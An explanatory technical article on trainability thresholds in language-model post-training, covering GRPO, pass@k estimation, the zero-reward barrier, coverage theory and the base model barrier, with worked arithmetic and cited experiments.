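# Trainability thresholds: when a training method starts to work only after a model has reached some prior competence

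## How a model learns from its own attempts

Language models first learn by imitating text that people wrote. In a later family of training methods, the model attempts a task, something scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. These methods include reinforcement learning on checkable problems, self-critique and self-play. With the same data and budget, the same method can fail to improve a weak model but greatly improve a somewhat stronger one. A *trainability threshold* is the level of prior competence at which a method starts to work.

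In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) writes that reinforcement learning "amplifies successes" but "cannot manufacture them," and describes a run in which the model was below such a threshold. An automatic checker gave each attempt 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The average reward was 0.000 for 156 training steps, although nothing had crashed. The task, which the book's record describes only as "far past the base model's reach," was so hard that every attempt failed, so the method had no success to build on.

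That diagnosis needs some support, because a reward can stay at zero for other reasons. Verma's first run on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown also failed, because a 256-token length limit cut off every attempt before it reached an answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the reward rose to 2.96 out of about 3. In the 156-step case, Verma kept the setup but switched to an easier task with a path to harder ones, and the reward began to climb, which suggests that the original task's difficulty was the problem.

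The abilities a model needs before each of these methods works depend on its earlier training and on where the scores come from.

### The stages of training

Training starts with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. The model gets most of its knowledge this way, but not the habit of answering questions. Verma points out that a freshly pretrained model asked for the capital of France may reply with more quiz questions, since that's what usually follows a quiz question.

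*Mid-training* continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more selective mixture of data, with more mathematics, code and written instructions. The term has no settled definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and the final, narrower training, while *OctoThinker* (2025) defines it partly by its aims, including preparing the model for later stages.

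*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers by raising the probability of the tokens the demonstrator wrote. This mostly teaches form, which matters more than it sounds. One of Verma's search agents wrote malformed queries, which all failed the same format check, until it had imitated a few hundred good ones. *Reinforcement learning* usually comes last. It scores whatever the model produces instead of giving it an answer to copy.

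*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) shows the relative scale of the training stages for a family of language models of the same name. The Allen Institute for AI built the models and published the whole training pipeline. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens and mid-training used 100 billion. Then came SFT, preference tuning (learning from pairs of better and worse answers), and reinforcement learning on roughly 100,000 prompts. For the larger model, with 32 billion parameters, everything up to SFT took about 47 days and everything after that took about nine.

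The *base model* for a training method is the model as it stands when that method begins. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, reinforcement learning begins from a model that has already gone through SFT and preference tuning. For a variant called RL-Zero, it begins straight after the pretraining stages. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and written-out reasoning into the mid-training mixture, so even RL-Zero's base model has already been trained on worked solutions of the kind it will have to produce.

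Developers save copies of a model's parameters, called *checkpoints*, during training. A researcher can try a later training method on an early checkpoint, which is about the cleanest way to vary prior competence while holding everything else constant. In one experiment in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the researchers pretrained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, took checkpoints 5,000 to 10,000 steps apart, and put each through the same SFT and reinforcement learning, so that only the amount of pretraining differed.

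### One step of reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a procedure called a *verifier* scores each finished attempt, usually as right or wrong. Olmo 3's verifiers for mathematics and code check only the final result, not the steps that led to it. The mathematics verifier cleans up the model's final answer, compares it with a reference answer using a symbolic algebra library, and returns 1 or 0. The code verifier runs the submitted program on test cases. Ettinger and colleagues tried rewarding the fraction of tests passed, and also rewarding only programs that pass all of them.

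The next job is to turn scores into a change in the model. A score of 1 means little by itself, since the question might have been trivial. An older algorithm, PPO, therefore trains a second network, often about as large as the model, to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimization or *GRPO*, which takes its expectation from the model's other attempts at the same question. One step goes like this:

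1. The model produces a group of complete attempts, called *rollouts*, at one question. Sampling is random, so the rollouts differ. The *DeepSeekMath* run used 64 per question; eight or sixteen will do for a smaller run.
2. The verifier scores each rollout, giving rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's *advantage*:

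$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

4. The update raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage, and lowers it for those with a negative one. A clipping rule cuts off the push once a token's probability has moved by about 20 percent.
5. The updated model samples fresh rollouts, and the cycle repeats.

Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If a solution contains a mistake but still reaches the right answer, the mistake becomes more likely too. The method relies on these effects averaging out over many rollouts.

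Here is the arithmetic for groups of four:

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

(Strictly, the last two rows divide zero by zero. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, as Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, do in their statement of the formula, and the advantages come out as exactly zero.)

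The model learns nothing from four failures, not even what to avoid, because GRPO only compares attempts with one another. Scoring wrong answers −1 instead of 0 doesn't help, because the mean also drops to −1 and every difference from it is still zero. An all-right group gives no update for the same reason, but this matters little, since the model can evidently answer the question already. Every group in the 156-step run was all wrong.

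The original GRPO objective also penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. This penalty can still change the parameters when all the rewards are equal, but it carries no information about the task.

Later versions of the algorithm handle these groups differently, but the model still learns nothing from them. Ettinger and colleagues discard any group with identical rewards and sample replacements until the batch is full. This saves computation but works only if some groups have mixed rewards. They also skip the division by the standard deviation because, they argue, it gives too much weight to questions that are much too hard or much too easy. A single correct rollout among 64 gets an advantage of about 7.9 with the division and 0.98 without it. For a model that barely manages the task, the extra weight from the division isn't obviously a fault.

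How often a question yields a mixed group, with both successful and failed attempts, depends on the model's success rate and the group size. A model can improve even when few groups are mixed. Verma trained a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition mathematics with eight rollouts per question. About 70 percent of the steps showed zero reward and zero loss. Verma had drafted an order to stop the run, but then checked the remaining steps and found mixed groups, an average reward of 0.48, and steady improvement in the model.

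### Pass@1 and pass@k

Distinguishing problems a model almost never solves from ones it never solves requires a measure that allows repeated attempts. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* independent attempts at a problem is correct, so *pass@1* is the success rate of a single attempt. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used pass@k to evaluate Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. They show three problems from their test set on which the 12-billion-parameter version had single-attempt success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The first is to write a function that adds one to each number in a list. The last is to write one that undoes a simple scrambling of a string, and a group of eight rollouts on it would nearly always all be wrong.

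The obvious way to measure pass@k is to make *k* attempts and see whether any succeeds, but the result is very noisy. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number *n* of attempts, count the *c* correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

for each problem, then average over problems. The fraction is the share of all possible *k*-sized selections from the *n* attempts that contain no correct one.

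The group of four attempts with a single success has *n* = 4 and *c* = 1. Four attempts make six possible pairs, and three of those pairs leave out the correct attempt, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. A shortcut uses the measured success rate of 0.25 to compute 1 − (1 − 0.25)², which gives 0.44. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased, giving estimates that are too low on average for *k* above 1. The bias nearly disappears with many samples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives pass@10 as about 0.94 for 50 correct out of 200, which is the shortcut's answer; counting combinations as above gives 0.948.

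The formula assumes that the *n* attempts are independent draws from the model on the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against using the number of test cases run on a single program as *n*, which measures something else. A pass@k score also depends on the sampling settings. For one Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is) was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

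An estimate of zero is the hardest to interpret. If none of the *n* attempts succeeds, the estimate is zero for every *k* up to *n*, but even 200 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of one in ten thousand. Above zero, pass@k distinguishes between models that all score poorly on pass@1. Codex solved 28.8 percent of the test problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2 percent with a hundred. Smaller GPT models without Codex's training on code stayed close to zero even with a hundred.

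The two measures can also diverge during training. *DeepSeekMath*'s GRPO run, which used scores from a trained reward model rather than a verifier, started from a model that already got 46.8 percent of a competition-level benchmark right and raised that to 51.7 percent. Majority-vote accuracy over many answers also rose, but pass@k did not. This suggests that training made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but did not help it solve the rest. Researchers disagree about whether longer or better-designed training can overcome this limit, and Plyusov and colleagues cite work on both sides.

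### Scores without an answer key

RLVR needs a verifier, and there isn't one for an essay or a piece of advice. For open-ended chat, Ettinger and colleagues instead use a second language model to score each response between 0 and 1. In *self-critique*, the model is its own judge. It writes several answers, then grades them, compares them in pairs or looks for mistakes, and training favors the answers it rated highest. Because no outside fact enters the score, any improvement must come from the model being better at judging answers than at writing them, a difference known as the *generation-verification gap*. If its judgments are no better than chance, training pushes it in a random direction, and if it consistently rates confident nonsense highest, training leads it to produce more confident nonsense.

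In *self-play*, the model (or several copies of it) also provides the opponent or the problems. In a game such as chess or Go, the model plays against itself, and the rules decide who won. Self-play for language models more often has a *proposer*, which sets problems, and a *solver*, which answers them. The solver's score may come from a verifier, for instance one that runs its code, or, where no verifier exists, from whether an answer agrees with the majority of the solver's own attempts. The proposer's score is usually highest for problems that the solver gets right only some of the time. A proposer that can only write trivial or impossible problems still leaves the solver with groups of attempts that are all right or all wrong.

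## What a trainability threshold is

How much a model gains from training depends on the base model $M$, the method $A$, the set of tasks $T$ and the budget $B$:

$$G(M, A, T, B) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{score}_T(A_B(M))\big] - \text{score}_T(M)$$

Here $A_B(M)$ is the model produced by training $M$ with method $A$ on budget $B$, and both scores are measured on problems held out from training. The formula averages over runs because two runs with identical settings sample different rollouts and can end with very different scores.

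A trainability threshold is a narrow range of prior competence over which the gain $G$ rises from near zero to a large value, when base models of different strengths are trained with the same method, tasks and budget. The gain shrinks again for very strong models because they have little left to learn, but this ceiling is a separate effect. "Narrow", "near zero" and "large" have no agreed values, so anyone who reports a threshold has to choose them. A gain smaller than the scatter between repeated runs should probably count as zero.

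The closest published idea is *reachability*. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the best expected score that training can reach from a given checkpoint, within a stated budget and using a stated family of procedures. Reachability depends on the best procedure in the family, so the failure of one method does not put an upper limit on it. A trainability threshold, by contrast, is defined for a single method, so a model can be below the threshold for one method and above it for another.

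Mao and colleagues trained checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B on synthetic school arithmetic, using 500 steps of reinforcement learning for each. A checkpoint from early in pretraining, after 34 billion tokens, gained 0.4 percentage points on average. One from the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, started at 2.5 percent and gained 79.5 points, and even its worst run finished above 60 percent.

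In this experiment, the amount of pretraining was a better guide to prior competence than the starting score. Two of the checkpoints started at 3.5 percent, but their best runs ended at 8.5 and 55 percent. The checkpoint that gained 79.5 points started lower than either of them. Single-attempt accuracy near zero evidently doesn't capture differences between checkpoints that greatly affect the results of training.

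The threshold also moves when anything else in the formula changes. After 462 billion tokens of pretraining, OLMo-2 trained with reinforcement learning scored 97.5 percent on looking up invented facts (guessing gives 25 percent) but only 8.5 percent on arithmetic. For the fully pretrained model, replacing the verifier's scores with coin tosses cut the average arithmetic gain from 79.5 points to 4.3. A claim such as "7-billion-parameter models are too small for reinforcement learning" is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies the task, the amount of pretraining and the reward.

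A training method's results can depend on the base model without there being a threshold. In the chess experiments of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretraining loss predicts the score after a fixed amount of reinforcement learning, and the score rises steadily as the base model improves. Whether methods usually start to work gradually or abruptly is an open question.

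### Things that resemble a threshold

Some capabilities appear as models grow or see more data, without any training aimed at them. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to imitate people playing the video game Minecraft. The models began to build crafting tables, an early step in the game, only with more than 5,000 hours of video. This is a change in the starting score, $\text{score}_T(M)$, whereas a trainability threshold is a change in the gain. The gain can rise even when the starting score does not. The main model's own play stopped improving about a third of the way through its training, but a further round of imitation on a narrower set of games kept giving better results when it started from later checkpoints.

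*Grokking* is a sudden improvement after a long plateau within a single run. It isn't a threshold in prior competence, because the base model stays the same and only the number of training steps changes. It can be mistaken for one, because a run that stops during the plateau looks like a run on a model that can't learn. The chess study cites work by Sun and colleagues in which some problems showed such late jumps and others never improved. A jump within a run can also come from a change in the training settings. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning alone, improved sharply at step 8,200, when its developers doubled the maximum length of its answers.

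Slow learning is harder to rule out, since at any one training budget it may look exactly like a failure to learn, and the only real test is to train for longer. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, trained a model on its own correct solutions to addition problems. With the plain version of the method, the model generally did badly on sums of a given length until it had become good at sums one digit shorter. Someone who stopped early might have concluded that the model was below the threshold for five-digit sums, when it only needed more training.

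Finally, a model may have a skill that the test fails to bring out. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Alibaba's Qwen base models did much worse on mathematics with their official chat template (the fixed text that marks who is speaking) than without it. It concludes that the usual starting score for reinforcement learning on these models is probably too low. If so, some of the apparent gain comes from the model getting used to the template. A better prompt or a few worked examples would reveal the hidden skill before any training. The distinction between bringing out a skill and teaching it isn't sharp, because reinforcement learning that makes rare correct answers common also, in a sense, brings out something already there.

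### Three reported cases

The two cases from 2022 involve models that are tiny by current standards, but people still cite them as early examples.

*STaR* was one of the first methods for training a language model on its own written reasoning. Given a few worked examples, the model writes reasoning and an answer for each problem in a large set. The method keeps the attempts that reach the right answer, fine-tunes the original model on them, and repeats the process with the improved model. For problems the model gets wrong, a variant called *rationalization* provides the correct answer as a hint, asks for reasoning that leads to it, and removes the hint from the training example.

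Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that started below 1 percent on two-digit addition and close to zero on longer sums. After 16 rounds it scored 89.5 percent on sums of one to five digits. They also report, in a single sentence of their conclusion and without scores, that the older GPT-2 couldn't start improving even on arithmetic. They infer that the first round works only if the model already does better than chance.

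That is consistent with a threshold but is weak evidence for one, because comparing two models that differ in size and training data can't show that the change happens over a narrow range. GPT-J's result on harder problems is better documented. On a set of grade-school word problems, the same method raised its accuracy from 3.1 percent to only 10.7 percent, so being ready to learn addition didn't mean GPT-J could learn much else this way.

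The Minecraft experiment is a cleaner comparison. Baker and colleagues set the goal of making a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, which requires a long sequence of intermediate items, and gave a reward for each item along the way. The model had to use a mouse and keyboard as a person does. Even collecting one log while facing a tree takes 60 consecutive attack actions, which Baker and colleagues put at a chance of $(1/2)^{60}$ for a naive random player, or about one in a billion billion. They ran reinforcement learning for about 1.3 million episodes from three starting points:

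| Starting point | Final reward | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost none | Occasional sticks; never reliably a log |
| Imitation of about 70,000 hours of video | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces, but no smelted iron |
| The same, plus further imitation of early-game videos | 25 | A diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent of episodes |

With the same method, task and budget, the gain depended greatly on the starting model. The model in the middle row learned everything up to a particular step and then stopped. Baker and colleagues think this is probably because its initial chance of smelting iron was too low, even with the materials in hand. They didn't report measuring that chance, so this remains a plausible guess. The method mattered too. When they removed a penalty that kept the strongest starting model close to its original behavior, it stalled after 100,000 episodes with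 only the earliest items. It had apparently forgotten later skills before it could use them. Three starting models are too few to show how narrow the range of competence is over which training begins to work.

DeepSeek's report deals most directly with current methods. Its developers first tried reinforcement learning on a model with 7 billion parameters and on a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. Their answers became repetitive as they grew longer, and were no more accurate. The developers then moved to models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters and saw substantial gains. The largest became DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 2024 competition. The developers concluded that reinforcement learning from a base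 model depends heavily on "the underlying model capacity".

The passage on the failures gives no scores or training lengths, and other results in the same paper are evidence against size as the explanation. DeepSeek also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics, for about 10,000 updates. It scored 22.3 percent on the 2024 competition, compared with 7.9 percent for the ordinary instruction-tuned version of that model. On the 2025 competition, which took place after the base model's release, the scores were 18.1 and 4.6 percent. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists a higher score for a later model, MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, which was trained from a 7-billion-parameter base model and reached 56.4 percent on the 2024 problems. DeepSeek's own run on a 32-billion-parameter model reached 47.0 percent.

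Small models can also learn the skill without reinforcement learning. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on answers from the full DeepSeek-R1, and it scored 55.5 percent. So the early small models may well have been below a threshold, but that threshold probably depended more on what they had learned in pretraining and on the training recipe than on their number of parameters.

### False thresholds

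A model can fail completely for reasons that have little to do with the skill the experimenter cares about. In *VeriGraph*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to analyze data while recording the evidence for each conclusion. The model had to use special commands to link a computed value to a claim, derive one claim from others, and submit the final claims for judging. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, many attempts left out required commands, broke the output format or ended without submitting anything, so the judge rarely had a final answer to score.

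The same base model, Qwen3-8B, scored 62.35 overall on the study's benchmarks when it could write ordinary Python code and answer in plain text, so someone looking only at the rewards might have wrongly decided that it was too weak to learn data analysis. Jin and colleagues fixed the problem by first training the model to imitate about 36,000 examples from a stronger model. After this stage the score was 70.42, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 73.68.

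Format was only part of the obstacle, however. A version that practiced the individual steps but never saw complete worked solutions followed the format well and still scored only 37.78 overall. It had trouble combining the steps over a long task. This technically meets the definition of a threshold for doing data analysis in this notation, but it shouldn't be treated as a threshold for data analysis in general.

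The opposite mistake is to assume that a large gain means the model learned from the verifier. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, from correct rewards and 21.4 points from random ones. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Most of Qwen's gain needed no verifier, so one can't conclude from the correct-reward result alone that it was above the threshold for learning from one.

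There are several explanations for how a coin toss can improve a model:

- GRPO's clipping rule may favor whatever the model already tends to do, which for this Qwen model includes a useful habit of reasoning in code.
- The model may have seen the test. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 percent of them, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model.
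- *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are, and that stronger models benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers for the coin toss to reward.

Mao and colleagues found gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorized test questions can't fully explain the gains. They also trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from just after the start of mid-training, on the same saved answers with the same random rewards. When the later checkpoint had written the answers, the earlier checkpoint gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. The quality of the answers can't explain that difference, because both trained on the same ones.

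In another test, they replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent on real questions. Without it, no run got above 23 percent at any point. Training on random tokens seems unlikely to teach arithmetic, so the model was presumably getting better at using what it already knew.

The best runs make the effect look more reliable than it is, because identifying them requires the correct answers. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change from random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, with gains above 10 points at only three checkpoints. This instability may partly explain why other experiments found little benefit for OLMo2.

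A run with random rewards is still a useful control for anyone claiming to have found a threshold. Correct rewards beat random ones by only 7.7 points on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but by about 75 points on synthetic arithmetic for OLMo-2 at the end of pretraining.

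## The chance of sampling a success

GRPO gets no learning signal from a model too weak to produce any successes. This problem is called the *zero-reward barrier*, and simple arithmetic gives the probability of encountering it.

### Groups with at least one success

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt. All $G$ attempts in a group fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, so the group contains at least one success with probability

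$$1-(1-p)^G$$

A useful group also needs a failure, but at low success rates it almost always has one. Take a training step with 48 prompts and 16 rollouts for each, 768 rollouts in all:

| Success rate $p$ | Chance that a group has a success | Groups with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.9% | About 7 per training step |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | One in 13 training steps |
| 0.0001% | 0.0016% | One in about 1,300 training steps |

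On an ordinary benchmark the last two models look the same, since both score zero. Over 1,000 training steps, though, the model in the middle row gets about 77 groups to learn from, while the one in the bottom row has nearly an even chance of getting none. (How quickly training takes off after the first few successes is a separate matter.)

Redistributing the rollouts among prompts doesn't help much. When successes are this rare, the expected number of successes is the number of rollouts times $p$, so 768 attempts at one prompt produce a first success no sooner than 16 attempts at each of 48 prompts.

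The average success rate can also be misleading, because the number of useful groups depends on how successes are spread across problems. A model that solves every problem 1 percent of the time produces seven useful groups per training step. A model that solves one problem in fifty half the time, and never solves the others, has the same average but produces about one.

A language model assigns some probability to every possible string of tokens, so no solution is impossible. In practice, the model has to sample a correct solution within the training budget. Complete correct solutions that it samples often enough within that budget are in its *effective support*. The effective support depends on the budget as well as the model, because ten times as many rollouts will include solutions that are ten times rarer.

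In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with RLVR on about 1,000 difficult questions. The training brought only marginal gains, even though they discarded groups with uniform results. They attribute this kind of failure to problems on which the model's success rate is effectively zero, and point out that one wrong intermediate step can derail a small model's whole solution. To address this, they reward individual steps that resemble an expert's.

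### Long tasks

The remark about a single wrong step explains why success rates can be so tiny in models that seem fairly competent. If a solution has $L$ steps, the model gets each one right with probability $r$, and any mistake is fatal, then

$$p = r^L$$

For a task of 50 steps, with the same 48 groups of 16:

| Reliability per step | Chance that the whole solution is right | Groups with a success |
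|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.0000018% | One in about 72,000 training steps |
| 0.80 | 0.0014% | One in about 91 training steps |
| 0.90 | 0.52% | Nearly 4 per training step |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | About 35 per training step |

Raising the per-step success rate from 0.8 to 0.9 multiplies the success rate on a 50-step task by $(0.9/0.8)^{50}$, or about 360. The second model would seem only slightly better in a test of single steps, but reinforcement learning on the full task would give it plenty of successes to learn from and the first model almost none. On a five-step task, the same models succeed 33 and 59 percent of the time, which is enough for both to learn. Under this mechanism, the threshold is therefore at a higher per-step reliability for longer tasks.

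Real solutions don't behave quite like this, because a model can notice a mistake and go back. If a model with a reliability of 0.8 repairs half of its errors, its effective reliability is 0.9, so checking its own work could raise the chance of success by the same factor of 360.

Problems also differ in difficulty. If the reliability is 0.9 on half of the problems and 0.7 on the other half, the average is still 0.8, but the average success rate is 0.26 percent, about 180 times higher than if every problem had a reliability of 0.8. Nearly all the successes come from the easier half. When difficulty varies, training can therefore begin at a lower average reliability than in the table, though only on the easier problems.

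### Coverage

Theorists use the word *coverage* for how much probability a base model places on good responses. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it with a single number, the coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the base model's probability of giving response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi^*$ is the model that training aims for. The coefficient is the largest factor by which training must raise the probability of any response. Informally, it is the number of responses one must draw from the base model to get a good one by chance. The coefficient is about 70,000 in the 50-step task with a reliability of 0.8 per step, if $\pi^*$ always gives the one correct solution.

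Foster and colleagues ask how far a cleverer algorithm could get around this. They separately count the responses the algorithm scores and the responses it samples from a model. Earlier work had shown that an algorithm that seeks out informative responses can score only a few of them even when coverage is poor. But it still needs many samples. Up to constants, and under some technical conditions, any algorithm in their framework must draw at least $C_{\text{cov}}$ samples on some task, unless it scores a sizable fraction of all possible responses.

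In the proof, one good response is hidden among a huge number of bad ones. An algorithm can find it in two ways, both of which take a lot of computation. It can draw from the base model about $C_{\text{cov}}$ times, or it can search for parameter settings that make the good response likely, but the number of settings to try grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

The target $\pi^*$ balances reward against a penalty for moving away from the base model. A strong penalty keeps the target close to the base model, which limits how large the coefficient can be. A low coefficient can therefore mean either that the base model is good or that the training goal is modest.

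Ordinary methods do worse than the lower bound suggests, because they score every response they sample. For online DPO, a method that learns from scored pairs of the model's own responses, Foster and colleagues cite a proof that the number of scored responses must also grow with the coefficient. Their algorithm avoids this by drawing many responses from the base model and scoring one only if it differs enough from those already seen. This reduces the number of checks, which matters when checking is slow or expensive, but the algorithm still has to draw the samples.

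Foster and colleagues also show that the computation a search needs can depend heavily on whether it treats a response as a whole or in pieces. If the base model gives the right next token half the time, training never needs to raise any one token's probability by more than a factor of 2, but it needs to raise the probability of a whole 50-token response by a factor of $2^{50}$, about a million billion. If an algorithm can return to a partial response and continue from there, the computation it needs can depend on the smaller factor. The guarantee requires the ideal model to have a particular token-by-token form, and they present the result as a proof of concept.

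A single coefficient has an obvious weakness, since one hopeless prompt can make it enormous. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle* (no connection to the Chen of the Codex paper), replace it with a *coverage profile*:

$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

The response $y$ is drawn from a reference distribution $\pi$, and $\hat\pi$ is the base model. The profile is the share of reference responses that are at least $N$ times less likely under $\hat\pi$ than under $\pi$, so a low value is good.

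Suppose the reference always gives the one correct response to each of 100 problems. The base model gives it 5 percent of the time on 90 of them, 0.05 percent of the time on seven, and never on three. Then $\text{Cov}_{100}$ is 10 percent and $\text{Cov}_{10{,}000}$ is 3 percent. These are also roughly the shares of problems that remain unsolved after 100 and 10,000 attempts per problem. Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, the profile determines up to constants how well a model does at *best-of-N*, which means drawing $N$ responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. With a right-or-wrong verifier, the best-of-N success rate is pass@N.

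Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy, the average penalty for giving low probability to the token that came next, and doesn't directly optimize coverage. The average can be low even when the penalty is very high in a few cases. Chen and colleagues trained small models on a graph-reasoning task and found that cross-entropy kept falling while coverage sometimes got worse. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest cross-entropy gave worse pass@N than choosing one with a method designed for coverage.

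The average can also make coverage look much worse than it is. A model that gives zero probability to one very rare response is infinitely far from the data by this measure, but it misses only that response. The distance also tends to grow with the length of the response. At a distance of 5, the standard inequality guarantees that at most 10 percent of responses are uncovered only when $N$ is above $10^{22}$. In the graph task, the distance grew in proportion to length, but coverage didn't get worse and best-of-N worked.

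Chen and colleagues trace this to the logarithm in the training objective. A model that gives many training examples far too little probability is penalized heavily for each, so it can't have the best overall score. This limits poor coverage without requiring the average to be small. The result describes the best-scoring model, which practical training may not find. They prove that coverage can still suffer under plain gradient descent as responses get longer, and that rescaling the gradients removes the problem in the simplified models they study.

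So a base model with a lower pretraining loss isn't necessarily a better starting point for reinforcement learning, although loss did predict the result in the earlier chess experiments. The best-of-N theorem doesn't settle the question, because reinforcement learning changes the model and best-of-N doesn't. Chen and colleagues say the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning to work are still unclear.

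### The base model barrier

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyzes a model that learns as it goes, using a simplified problem and *policy gradient*, the family of algorithms that includes GRPO. Each prompt has exactly one correct response, made of $L$ tokens with $k$ choices for each, so a random guess succeeds with probability $k^{-L}$. The network's internal features stay fixed and only a final linear layer learns. Some choice of weights for that layer scores every correct next token above the alternatives by some margin, so the model can represent the solution and the only difficulty is finding it.

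If the base model already solves a prompt with a reasonable probability $\alpha$, the number of verifier calls needed to make it reliable on such prompts grows roughly in proportion to $1/\alpha$, so a success rate of one in a hundred is not a major obstacle.

The trouble comes from the rest of the prompts. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu describe a base model $q$ by its *likelihood quantile*:

$$\mathcal{Q}_q(\varepsilon) = \sup\{\alpha : \Pr_x[\,q(y^*(x) \mid x) \le \alpha\,] \le \varepsilon\}$$

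The quantile is the lowest success rate among the prompts that remain after removing the fraction $\varepsilon$ on which the base model does worst. It is essentially the inverse of the coverage profile. In the example of 100 problems, the quantile is 5 percent for $\varepsilon$ = 10 percent, 0.05 percent for $\varepsilon$ = 5 percent, and zero for $\varepsilon$ = 2 percent.

To reduce the average error to $\varepsilon$, policy gradient with a verifier for the final answer needs a number of verifier calls that grows like $1/\mathcal{Q}_q(\varepsilon)$, up to a ceiling of about $k^L$, which is enough to try every possible response. In the example, $1/\mathcal{Q}_q(\varepsilon)$ is about 20 for an error of 10 percent and 2,000 for an error of 5 percent, and an error of 2 percent requires exhaustive search. The *base model barrier* is this change from a manageable number of calls to an astronomical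 one when the target error is too low for the base model's ability.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that a better algorithm can't always remove this barrier, because for some tasks every algorithm with access to the base model and an outcome verifier needs nearly as many calls. They also prove that, in the worst case, no pretraining method can get around it by leaving a small but usable chance of success on every prompt. With too few labeled examples to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, any pretraining method can end up with a quantile no better than random guessing. Once there are comfortably more examples, ordinary training already reaches that error, so reinforcement learning has little to add.

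In a test on synthetic data, each response had 128 tokens, with 32 choices per token, and prompts fell into 32 clusters. After pretraining, four clusters had a success probability below one in a trillion. Policy gradient then ran for 4,000 steps with 1,024 samples per step. About 500,000 of those samples would have come from the four clusters, so unless improvement carried over from other prompts, the expected number of successes there was less than one-millionth. No improvement carried over, and the success probability in those clusters stayed effectively zero while the overall error leveled off.

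*Process rewards* score the steps of a response as well as its outcome. In the theoretical setting, a checker reports after each token whether the response is correct so far, so the learner can try next tokens until one passes and keep it. Even if the learner starts from random guessing, this reduces the number of tries needed from about $k^L$ to about $L \times k$. For the synthetic task, the number falls from roughly $10^{193}$ to about 4,100, apart from the factors that depend on the margin. The base model now needs only a fair chance of continuing a correct partial response. In the same experiment with process rewards, the average success probability in the four clusters rose and the overall error kept falling.

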